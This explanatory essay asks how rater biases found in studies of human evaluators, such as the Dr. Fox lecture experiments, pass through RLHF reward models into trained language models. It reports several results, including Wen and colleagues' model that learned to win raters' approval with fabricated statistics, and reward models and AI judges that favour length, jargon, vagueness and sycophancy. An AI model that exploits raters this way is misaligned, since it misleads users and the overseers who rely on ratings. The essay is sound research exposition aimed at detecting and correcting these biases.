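# Which Findings About Fooled Human Evaluators Carry Over to Models Trained on Human Feedback

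## How human approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers and choose the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those choices, and training shifts the language model toward answers the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and the developers of Claude, Llama and many other assistants have used it since. Because RLHF relies on human judgment, much older research on lectures, job interviews and essays may be relevant to it. In those settings, evaluators reward confidence, length and charm along with quality. Whether a finding from that research holds for a trained model depends on the steps between the person's judgment and the model's behaviour.

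In both settings, the performer is the person or model being judged, such as a teacher, a job candidate, or a model producing answers. The evaluator, or rater, scores or compares performances. Substance is the quality that the rating ought to measure, such as correctness or learning. A cue is a feature that raises ratings without being that quality, such as length or a confident tone.

In the early 1970s, an actor posing as "Dr. Myron L. Fox" lectured an audience of psychiatrists and psychologists on game theory in physician education. *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) reports that he had been coached to deliver double talk and contradictory statements charmingly. According to the statistics magazine *Significance*, every listener who filled out a questionnaire said he had stimulated their thinking.

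In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. On a question about open-access publishing, the model chose the wrong one of two options, that redirecting funds would bring publishers more money. It supported this choice with quotations full of figures on economic gains, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. The rater wrote "Agree!" and gave the statistics as the reason. Before RLHF, the model had chosen the same wrong option but supported it with general reasoning instead of figures. Determining whether RLHF taught the model to mislead requires comparing many answers, but in this example the rater approved a wrong answer because of how the model supported it.

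That rater was testing a finished model. Developers also collect judgments of the same kind as training data, and convert them into numbers.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The feedback stage requires a model that can already hold a conversation. After its first training, on web text, a language model only continues the text it is given. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book*, the raw Llama 3.1 405B model is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then runs on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and scraps of web text. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on sample questions and answers until it replies in the right form. The result is called the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and a language model's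 actions are its possible answers.

A rater then sees a prompt with two answers, usually from the model in training or a close relative, and marks the better one. The rater may be a contractor or an ordinary user of a chat product. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the same book, describes an early interface at Anthropic that offered eight grades, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. The researchers reduced each grade to a binary signal before fitting the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference. The signal also leaves out the rater's reason. Both answers may be wrong, since the rater only marks which one is better.

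Developers then build the reward model. They take a language model, replace its last layer so that it outputs a single number, and adjust it until the numbers reproduce the raters' choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, gives

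$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to every reward would change no prediction, so a reward means nothing on its own. For each recorded comparison, the fitting procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The procedure makes small corrections to reduce this loss over many comparisons, which moves the scores toward the raters' pattern of choices.

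The formula also runs backwards. Solving for the difference gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

so that if raters prefer A 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. An answer that wins 73% of its comparisons against another has a reward about 1 point higher. An even split corresponds to a difference of 0, and an 88% win rate to about 2. The researchers behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 recipe became the standard one, interpret the difference in the same way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), as the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other.

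The formula has no term for why the rater chose an answer. Suppose that raters who compare two equally correct answers pick the more confident one 73% of the time. A well-fitted reward model will then add about 1 point for the confident tone. Suppose also that raters pick a correct answer over a wrong one 73% of the time when the tone is the same, and that the two effects add. A confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one will then receive the same reward, and you can't tell from the reward alone how much came from tone and how much from correctness.

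In the last step the developers train the policy. The model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drive the model toward whatever text happened to score highest, including text unlike anything a rater ever compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

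$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\pi_0$ the base policy, and $D$ a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. A small $\beta$ means strong optimization pressure, so training heavily favours high-reward answers over what the base policy would have said. The calculation of how much a modest bias in the reward grows at a given $\beta$ comes later.

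No person needs to read the answers generated in this step, because the reward model scores them in place of the raters. Some methods don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, solves the same problem by training the policy directly on the paired choices. The raters' preferences still shape the policy, but researchers have no separate reward model to inspect for bias.

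### True quality, approval and predicted approval

Much of the confusion about fooled raters comes from conflating three quantities, which Wen and colleagues call the oracle, human and proxy rewards. The oracle reward is what the developer actually wants, such as a correct answer, and measuring it may take experts with no time limit. The human reward is what a rater approves, often in minutes. The proxy reward is what the policy trains on, usually a reward model's prediction of what a rater would approve.

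In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a program was truly correct if it passed every test in a benchmark that supplies an average of 34 tests per problem. The human evaluators had ten minutes with each program, and in a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check it. To imitate these evaluators automatically during training, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators' verdicts. The two-test reward was therefore a fair approximation of evaluators with little time, and a policy trained on it learned to satisfy them.

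A policy can exploit the gap between predicted approval and real approval, or the gap between approval and quality. In the first case, the results tend to look bad to people. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizing model that produced barely readable summaries after earlier researchers trained it on an automatic word-overlap score. In the second case, human review does not help much, because the reviewers have the blind spots that the policy exploits.

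Research on lecturers and job candidates is almost entirely about the gap between approval and quality. It has little bearing on the gap between predicted and real approval, because lecture audiences fill in their own questionnaires rather than having a trained model predict their answers. Some of this research also measured less than its reputation suggests. Ware and Williams point out that the original Fox study recorded listeners' satisfaction but did not test what they had learned, so it measured approval but not quality.

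### Four questions for any finding about human evaluators

For a human finding to hold for a trained model, the cue has to survive each step of the procedure above.

1. Does the same cue sway the people who rate model outputs? These raters work under conditions of their own. They read text, so a lecturer's gestures and vocal warmth drop out while length and a confident tone remain. They usually compare two answers side by side, and a cue can affect that choice only if the answers differ in it. It also matters who the rater is. Lambert mentions an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. A person who has just stated an opinion is the likeliest to reward agreement with it. On Chatbot Arena, a public site whose votes many developers use, the person who asks the question does the judging.

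2. Does the reward model learn the cue? It sees only the text and the choices. A quirk that pulls some raters one way and others the opposite way may largely cancel out, while a bias that most raters share will look to the fitting procedure exactly like a standard of quality. Lambert lists several biases that pass easily from the data to the final model, among them a preference for long answers, for certain formatting, and for answers that open well. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's view even when it is wrong, which reflects something in the raters that written instructions to them seldom cover.

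3. Can the model produce the cue without the substance? A confident tone costs a language model nothing. Persuasive false evidence is harder, and Wen and colleagues observed that their model's inventions before RLHF were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy at least occasionally generates, so the answer may differ between a weak model and a strong one for the same cue.

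4. Does training push the cue further than a human performer would? A lecturer may see student ratings once a term. A policy in training receives a score for every answer it generates, over a great many answers, and the only built-in restraint is the penalty for leaving the base policy.

A human finding does not carry over in its original form if raters ignore the cue, the reward model does not pick it up, or the trained model cannot produce it without the substance. An effect that was small in a lecture hall may become large in a trained model, or stay small if the training penalty is high. A reward model can also pick up a cue that no rater cared about. This is a defect, but no human finding explains it, and the remedies that worked on people do not apply.

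### Other training signals

Current systems learn from other signals besides human approval. Lambert's *RLHF Book* describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training", the work developers do on a model after its first training on web text. Another piece is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a human rater, checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Lambert says most of the current innovation is in this method.

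Even the paired choices are often not made by people. Lambert writes that collecting human comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and that many newcomers to the method use another AI model's judgments or a ready-made reward model instead. Developers can also create pairs in which they already know which answer is better. One of his examples is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. The developer generates one poem with that condition in the prompt and one without, then labels the poem that meets it as preferred. In another method, a model checks each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the answer either meets or fails.

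How far the older research applies depends on the signal. A program that checks a mathematical result can't be charmed, although a partial check still leaves a gap, as the two-test rule did. With an AI judge, the question about raters remains, but it concerns a different kind of rater. Human approval now mainly influences the things no program can check. The RLHF Book describes preference training as mainly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where cue and substance are hardest to separate. One of its examples compares a blunt reply and a warm one to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. Warmth is arguably part of the help for that user, but it would be a cue in an answer about whether a contract clause is enforceable.

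Companies mostly do not disclose how much weight each signal carries in their commercial models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Anyone applying a finding about human evaluators to one of these models therefore usually does not know how much of its training came from human evaluators.

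## Checking that raters and reward models respond to the same cues

Researchers can use the same kind of experiment to test whether raters of model answers respond to a cue and whether a reward model learns that response from them. They change one feature of what is being rated, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the ratings change. Education researchers did this with lectures in the 1970s, after the Dr. Fox lecture left the main question open.

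### Where the evaluator finds the cue

The cues that can fool human evaluators come from the performance (lively delivery, a confident tone, length, jargon), the performer (reputation, price, good looks), or the relationship between performer and evaluator (flattery, lenient marking). These three kinds of cue carry over differently to a rater who sees only a prompt and two answers.

Information about who produced an answer mostly does not affect raters' choices or reward models' scores. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) compares voting on Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, to a blind taste test, because the voter talks to two anonymous models at once and picks the better one. A voter who does not know which company built either model cannot reward the company's reputation. Users of a single company's product know whose model they are using, but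 when the product offers them two drafts, both come from that company, and a reputation that lifts both equally does not change the choice. The reward model receives only the text. Findings about the effect of price labels or a lecturer's looks therefore have no obvious way to carry over to the trained model.

Some information about the author can still reach the judge. An answer can claim a credential in its own text, which makes the credential part of what is judged, and a regular voter may recognise a model from its phrasing. AI annotators are a larger exception. Findeis lists self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, among their faults, and hiding the author's name won't help if the judge is responding to familiar phrasing.

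Relationship cues such as leniency and praise depend on the rater being part of the relationship. A student gains from a lenient teacher, and a user receives a model's praise, but a contractor who compares two answers to a stranger's question experiences neither. Leniency also has no exact counterpart here, since models do not grade their users. The closest equivalent is a willingness to do whatever the user asks.

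### What the Dr. Fox lecture left open

Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published the original Dr. Fox study in 1973. Armstrong (1980) describes an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, with an impressive biography that the researchers had invented. He gave the hour-long lecture three times, to 55 people in all, with 30 minutes of discussion after each. The listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. They found the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, adds that the actor was funny, used visual aids well and had a warm smile that made listeners feel he cared about them.

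The biography and distinguished looks were facts about the performer, the voice and humour were features of the performance, and the smile affected his relationship with the audience. No audience heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker, a sound lecture from the same actor, or Dr. Fox without his biography, so we can't tell from this study which cue raised the ratings, or by how much. The questionnaire was also weak. According to commenters under the forum post *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, its questions included whether he seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and organised his material well. A listener could truthfully answer yes to all of these about an actor with a good script.

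Ware and Williams then ran an experiment with the missing controls. They varied a lecture's "seductiveness", meaning its charm and expressiveness, separately from the amount of content it covered. The 207 students each rated the lecture they had seen and took a 26-item test. According to the abstract, as excerpted in Discover magazine, students rated the seductive lectures higher and scored better on the test after them. They also scored better after lectures with more content. But ratings rose with content only when the delivery was dull. Charming lecturers who covered little were rated about as highly as those who covered a lot.

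The same two researchers repeated the design in 1976 and added motivation as a third factor. According to Knight, some students knew before the lecture that they would be tested, while others found out only afterwards. Students were significantly less satisfied with the low-content lecture than with the fuller ones when the delivery was flat. When it was expressive, their ratings again reflected neither how much the lecture covered nor how much they had learned.

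Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original video to new audiences and again got high ratings. They then tested other explanations and ruled out the famous one, that the lecture misleads listeners into believing they have learned something. According to the education blogger David Didau, even people who rated Dr. Fox a highly effective speaker knew, when asked about learning, that they had learned nothing. The usual RLHF comparison, "which answer is better?", is much closer to that overall rating than to the specific question about learning.

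Later work mostly finds that expressive teaching improves both students' evaluations of their teachers and how much they learn. *Teacher’s nonverbal expressiveness boosts students’ attitudes and achievements*, by Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, reports both effects from three controlled experiments on online teaching with 1,465 participants and a meta-analysis. *Instructors’ expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners’ prior knowledge is low* reports the opposite effect on learning for students who start out knowing little.

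A teacher's expressiveness is therefore at least partly substance, but an assertive tone in a written answer has no such benefit because it does not correct factual errors. The Dr. Fox finding most likely to carry over is the interaction that Ware and Williams found, in which a strong performance cue made ratings insensitive to content.

### Errors that raters of model answers miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran what amounts to the same experiment on text. It measured people, so it remains relevant even though the models are long obsolete. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to change only the manner of their answers, such as by using an authoritative or cautious tone, and also collected answers without these instructions. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. One group of online workers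 scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The instructions could have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the three researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

| Hidden instruction to the model | Answers raters marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
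|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short, simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Under every instruction, raters marked fewer answers as factually wrong than the researchers did, although the raters' guidelines told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters marked about one error for every eleven the researchers found in authoritative answers, and more than one for every two in cautious answers. They marked errors three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, while the researchers found errors more often in authoritative answers. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and each of their percentages rests on about 60 answers, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. The raters' percentages come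 from several times as many answers.

A confident tone had the same effect here as charm did in the lecture hall, but complex language did not. Raters marked nearly the same share of simple and technical answers as wrong, and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the technical ones. Complexity still correlated with higher quality scores (0.53, against 0.68 for assertiveness), but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may strike people as more assertive, so the correlations don't show which causes which.

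Hosking and colleagues also found that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, while factual errors lowered it much less. This is the closest evidence for a leniency effect, but it is weak because refusing a reasonable request is a real fault. Raters also had trouble judging one quality at a time. They marked an answer as factually wrong more often when the researchers paired it with a different prompt, which made it irrelevant but no less true. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick impression of the whole answer and then find errors to match.

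### Traits that recorded choices reward

Experiments of this kind are expensive, but developers already have large records of annotators' past choices. Findeis built a toolkit, *Feedback Forensics*, that searches these records for the traits that annotators encouraged or discouraged. He used it to show differences between expert, non-expert and AI annotators. A finding about one group of raters therefore may not hold for another, even when both provide data for model training.

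*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from the Skywork collection, which was used to train many of the best open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

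Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add their own hypothesis that strain changes what raters reward. If lasting strain pushes raters' choices the same way, its effect would not cancel out across them, and a team working under the same stressful conditions may well share that strain. Their paper includes a plan for measuring raters but no measurements yet.

A more basic limit is that recorded choices can't separate a cue from whatever usually comes with it. The answer with a list may also have been more thorough, and the answer with jargon may have been more expert. Isolating the cue's effect requires writing pairs of answers that differ only in the cue.

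### Reward models on answers that differ only in the cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs for five cues: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the cue (for instance, making it longer while changing nothing else), then rewrote that version to remove the cue. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any side effect of machine rewriting would be present in both texts.

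They built 100 pairs per cue. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical technique. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse. Three online workers judged each pair by majority vote, except for the vagueness pairs. Those required specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged them themselves. They then scored the same pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork data.

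The majority of raters chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of those pairs. For lists, however, the models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked it about as much.

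These raters chose the shorter answer about two times in three, although people are often said to reward length. Hosking and colleagues had found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. Both results can hold, because extra length usually adds content in ordinary answers, but in these pairs it added padding. The jargon results look similar. Annotators chose the jargon-laden answer slightly more than half the time in the training data, but only about one time in five when jargon was the only difference.

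In the sycophancy test, people chose the agreeable version about half the time, so they showed no overall preference for it, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But the raters had not written the opinions in the prompts, so the test can't rule out that people reward a model for flattering them.

Across the five cues, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call miscalibration. Part of this conflict is noise. On length, the three raters' agreement score was 71.9%, where a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75% if nobody called a tie. Two evaluators with identical preferences, each choosing the longer answer a third of the time at random, would still disagree on 44% of pairs. The gap between 33.7% and 60.1% is better evidence of a difference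 in preferences than the rate of disagreement is.

These raters lacked the reward models' leaning, some of which probably came from features that usually appear with the cue in the training data. That data also came from different raters working under different instructions. Label noise is another possible source. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a share of the pairs. The correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, at which point the choices carried no information. A reward model can therefore come to favor longer answers because its labels are noisy, even if no rater preferred them. The usual accuracy check gives little warning, since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped.

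### Repairing a reward model with added pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the reward models' leaning toward each cue by training them further on modified answer pairs. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer carried the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They made between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per cue, and for structure and jargon they also added ordinary Chatbot Arena examples. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

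| Cue | Change in how often the model scored the cue version higher | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

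The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, it moved the models toward people's average taste, from 60.1% to about 45%, but did not reliably improve agreement on individual pairs, as you would expect if the human verdicts on length were mostly close calls. For structure and sycophancy, the models were already at or below the human level, and more training against the cue probably moved them away from it. The added pairs always put the cue on the losing side, so they train the model to penalise the cue, whereas the aim is usually for the model to ignore it. The repair makes sense only for a cue that the model favours more than people do.

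Training against length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, but it lowered scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by about 0.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy with the repaired models, so it is still unknown whether the repair leads to less padded answers.

### AI models as judges

Many developers use a language model in place of the raters or the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on their pairs. The models chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

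In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had AI judges score answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and also give an overall preference. Across four judges, the overall preference had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. Naming the criteria did not determine how the judges weighted them, which matters for rubrics, though a rubric can also fix the weights in advance.

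Feuer and colleagues then altered the answers of their best-scoring model and had an AI judge score them again. Changing one salient fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never", lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. People did not rate the altered answers, so the experiment doesn't measure a gap between people and AI judges, and Hosking's raters also overlooked many factual errors. But the penalty for compression seems at odds with raters' preference for the shorter of two matched answers.

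AI judges follow people's votes fairly well overall. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models and found a correlation of 0.81 between their scores on Arena-Hard, an AI-judged benchmark, and their scores on Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's votes. Arena-Hard's correlations with two benchmarks that have known answers were only 0.40 and 0.51, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for Chatbot Arena. Eight models is a small sample, but in these results the AI judge agreed less with the answer keys than the voters did. Feuer and colleagues propose SOS-Bench as an alternative, which combines 19 tests of knowledge, safety and instruction following and has about 152,000 items with known answers.

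AI judges also tend to change their verdicts under pressure. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers and then pressed them to switch. Among the thirteen with a clean comparison, the median model switched in 91.4% of trials.

### Asking raters for their reasons

Wu's experiment with people is a good reason not to rely on asking raters whether a cue swayed them, even though asking would be easier. He adapted choice blindness, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose and asks them to explain the choice. Fifty online workers compared pairs of AI answers in the usual way. In four trials each, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Workers did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86 to 94%). Johansson and colleagues, who first swapped photographs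 of faces in this way, found that 87% of swaps went unnoticed.

In one case, the prompt was a question about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The worker chose an answer about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% does not measure how often training labels are wrong, because Wu swapped the answers after the workers had chosen, and a real project would have recorded their actual choice. It also overstates the blindness somewhat, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, for instance in the questionnaire afterwards. The experiment does undermine written explanations, because people readily gave plausible reasons for a choice they had not made. Raters who say they preferred an answer for its accuracy may still have been swayed by its confident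 tone.

### The paired-answer test

Anyone who wants to know whether a particular human finding reaches a particular reward model can run the experiment directly.

1. Write pairs of answers that differ only in the cue. Rewriting twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, helps, and someone should check that both versions make the same factual claims.
2. Collect choices from the kind of people who supply the training data, with authorship hidden and the order of the two answers random. To test flattery, use raters who wrote the prompts themselves.
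3. Compute $s$, the share of pairs in which people chose the version with the cue. The shift is $s - 50\%$.
4. Score both versions of every pair with the reward model, turn each difference in reward into a predicted probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and average these to get $\bar p$.
5. Compare $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ with $\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$. Both are now in units of reward.

In an invented example, a team writes 200 pairs that differ only in confidence of tone, and one rater judges each pair. Raters choose the confident version in 116 pairs, or 58%, which is 8 points above an even split. The 95% interval runs from about 51% to 65%, so the shift is probably real but could be tiny. With 1,000 pairs, the interval would narrow to about 3 points either way. The reward model's average predicted probability for the confident version is 71%, a shift of 21 points.

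In units of reward, the raters' 58% corresponds to about 0.32 and the model's 71% to about 0.90. The 0.90 is the reward gap, the difference in reward between answers with the cue and answers without it. The raters' preference accounts for about a third of the gap, and the other 0.58 arose during fitting of the reward model. Even at 65%, the top of the raters' interval, their preference would account for only about 0.6. Better instructions for the raters could at most remove the third that comes from their preference. Removing the rest requires work on the reward model, such as the added pairs.

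If the raters had shown a clear shift and the reward model none, the human finding would not carry over to the model, so there would be no need to borrow a remedy for it. If only the model had shifted, as happened with padding, the lecture-hall research would not explain the cause.

Step 4 uses probabilities because a reward model gives the same scores every time, while people vary. Counting how often the model scores the cue version higher and comparing that with $s$, which is roughly how Bharadwaj and colleagues' percentages were calculated, can therefore suggest excess bias where there is none. Suppose a model had learned the raters' taste exactly and added 0.32 for a confident tone. On 200 pairs that differ in nothing else, it would score the confident version higher every time, giving a count of 100% against the raters' 58%. This makes the size of such gaps hard to interpret, but the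 result on length still holds, because people and models fell on opposite sides of 50%.

The pairs so far contain equally correct answers, but the lecture experiments suggest that a cue does the most damage when the content is poor. A second set of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, can test that. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters choose the correct answer 80% of the time when both have a plain tone, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. If a confident tone added the same 0.32 to a wrong answer as to a correct one, the correct answer would still win about 74% of the time. If it wins only 65%, the confident tone added about 0.77 to the wrong answer, more than twice as much, presumably because raters checked the confident answer less carefully. A team that tested only correct answers would have missed more than half of the effect.

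## Calculating how far training amplifies a rater's bias

How often a trained model uses a cue depends on how strongly the reward model favours it (the reward gap), on the optimization pressure, and on how common the cue was before training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how these three factors combine. Their derivation is about sycophancy but applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

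### How training reweights the answers

The training objective in the first section is reward minus a penalty for distance from the base policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the trained policy's answers. This section follows Shapira and colleagues in writing the penalty's coefficient as $1/\beta$ instead of $\beta$. A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore $\beta = 10$, and a larger $\beta$ now means stronger pressure.

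Suppose the policy has reached the best possible balance of reward and penalty. Moving a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A then gains nothing. The move earns $r_A - r_B$ in reward and costs $1/\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' values of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. These amounts must match for every pair of answers, which is possible only if $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ equals $\beta r$ plus a constant. The ideal trained policy is therefore

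$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

To follow a cue through this formula, let $p$ be the share of base answers that carry it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over those answers, and $m_0$ the average over the rest. The odds of seeing the cue after training are

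$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $p'$ is the new share. The cue spreads exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, which means that it is over-represented among the high-reward answers the base policy already gives. When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in the share is roughly $\beta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. Under weak pressure, then, the test is whether the reward gap is positive.

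### A small preference under strong pressure

In an invented example, reward depends only on the cue, and 20% of the base model's answers carry it. Raters prefer the answer with the cue 55% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds that an answer carries the cue by $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.2\beta}$. At $\beta = 10$ this ratio is about 7.4, which raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 1.86 to 1, so 65% of answers carry the cue after training. At $\beta = 20$, 93% do.

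| $\beta$ | Raters prefer the cue 51% of the time | 55% | 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of the cue by 55/45, the odds at which raters prefer it. At $\beta = 10$, it multiplies them by $(55/45)^{10}$, or about 7.4. A 73% preference has a reward gap five times as large as a 55% preference, so it produces the same shares at a fifth of the pressure. Even a 51% preference makes the cue dominant if the pressure is high enough. A developer would struggle to detect a preference that small, because the paired-answer test would need about 9,600 pairs to measure it to within one percentage point.

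Values of $\beta$ in this range are plausible. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models with penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.05, equivalent to $\beta$ from 1,000 down to 20. But they measured reward in standard deviations instead of log odds, and they stopped each run after 600 steps, which may leave a policy well short of the ideal one.

The example's result also holds when reward varies for other reasons, as long as it varies in the same way among answers with and without the cue. That variation then contributes the same factor to $m_1$ and $m_0$, which cancels. Training on a reward model that gives correctness a lot of weight but also rewards a confident tone will still spread that tone if confident and hesitant answers are equally often correct.

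The step from 55% to a gap of 0.2 assumes that the cue wins 55% of the time against every kind of answer. According to Shapira and colleagues, the relevant quantity is the average of the log odds over all pairs in which only one answer has the cue. Suppose nine tenths of the sycophantic answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the last tenth are so absurd that they win 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are about −0.09, so weak pressure would make agreement rarer.

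A reward model that fits the raters imperfectly adds more uncertainty. Suppose all the relevant preferences lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted probabilities are off by 2 points on average. The paper's theorem then guarantees a positive gap only if the raters' average log odds exceed 0.22, slightly above the log odds of a 55% preference.

### What stops amplification and what reverses it

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy almost never or almost always shows the cue, so weak pressure has little effect. For example, it adds little sycophancy to a model that almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes. But strong pressure can make a rare cue common. If one base answer in a thousand carries the cue, a 55% preference raises the share to about 5% at $\beta = 20$, while a 73% preference raises it to 95% at $\beta = 10$. Only a cue that the base policy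 never produces is immune to this amplification.

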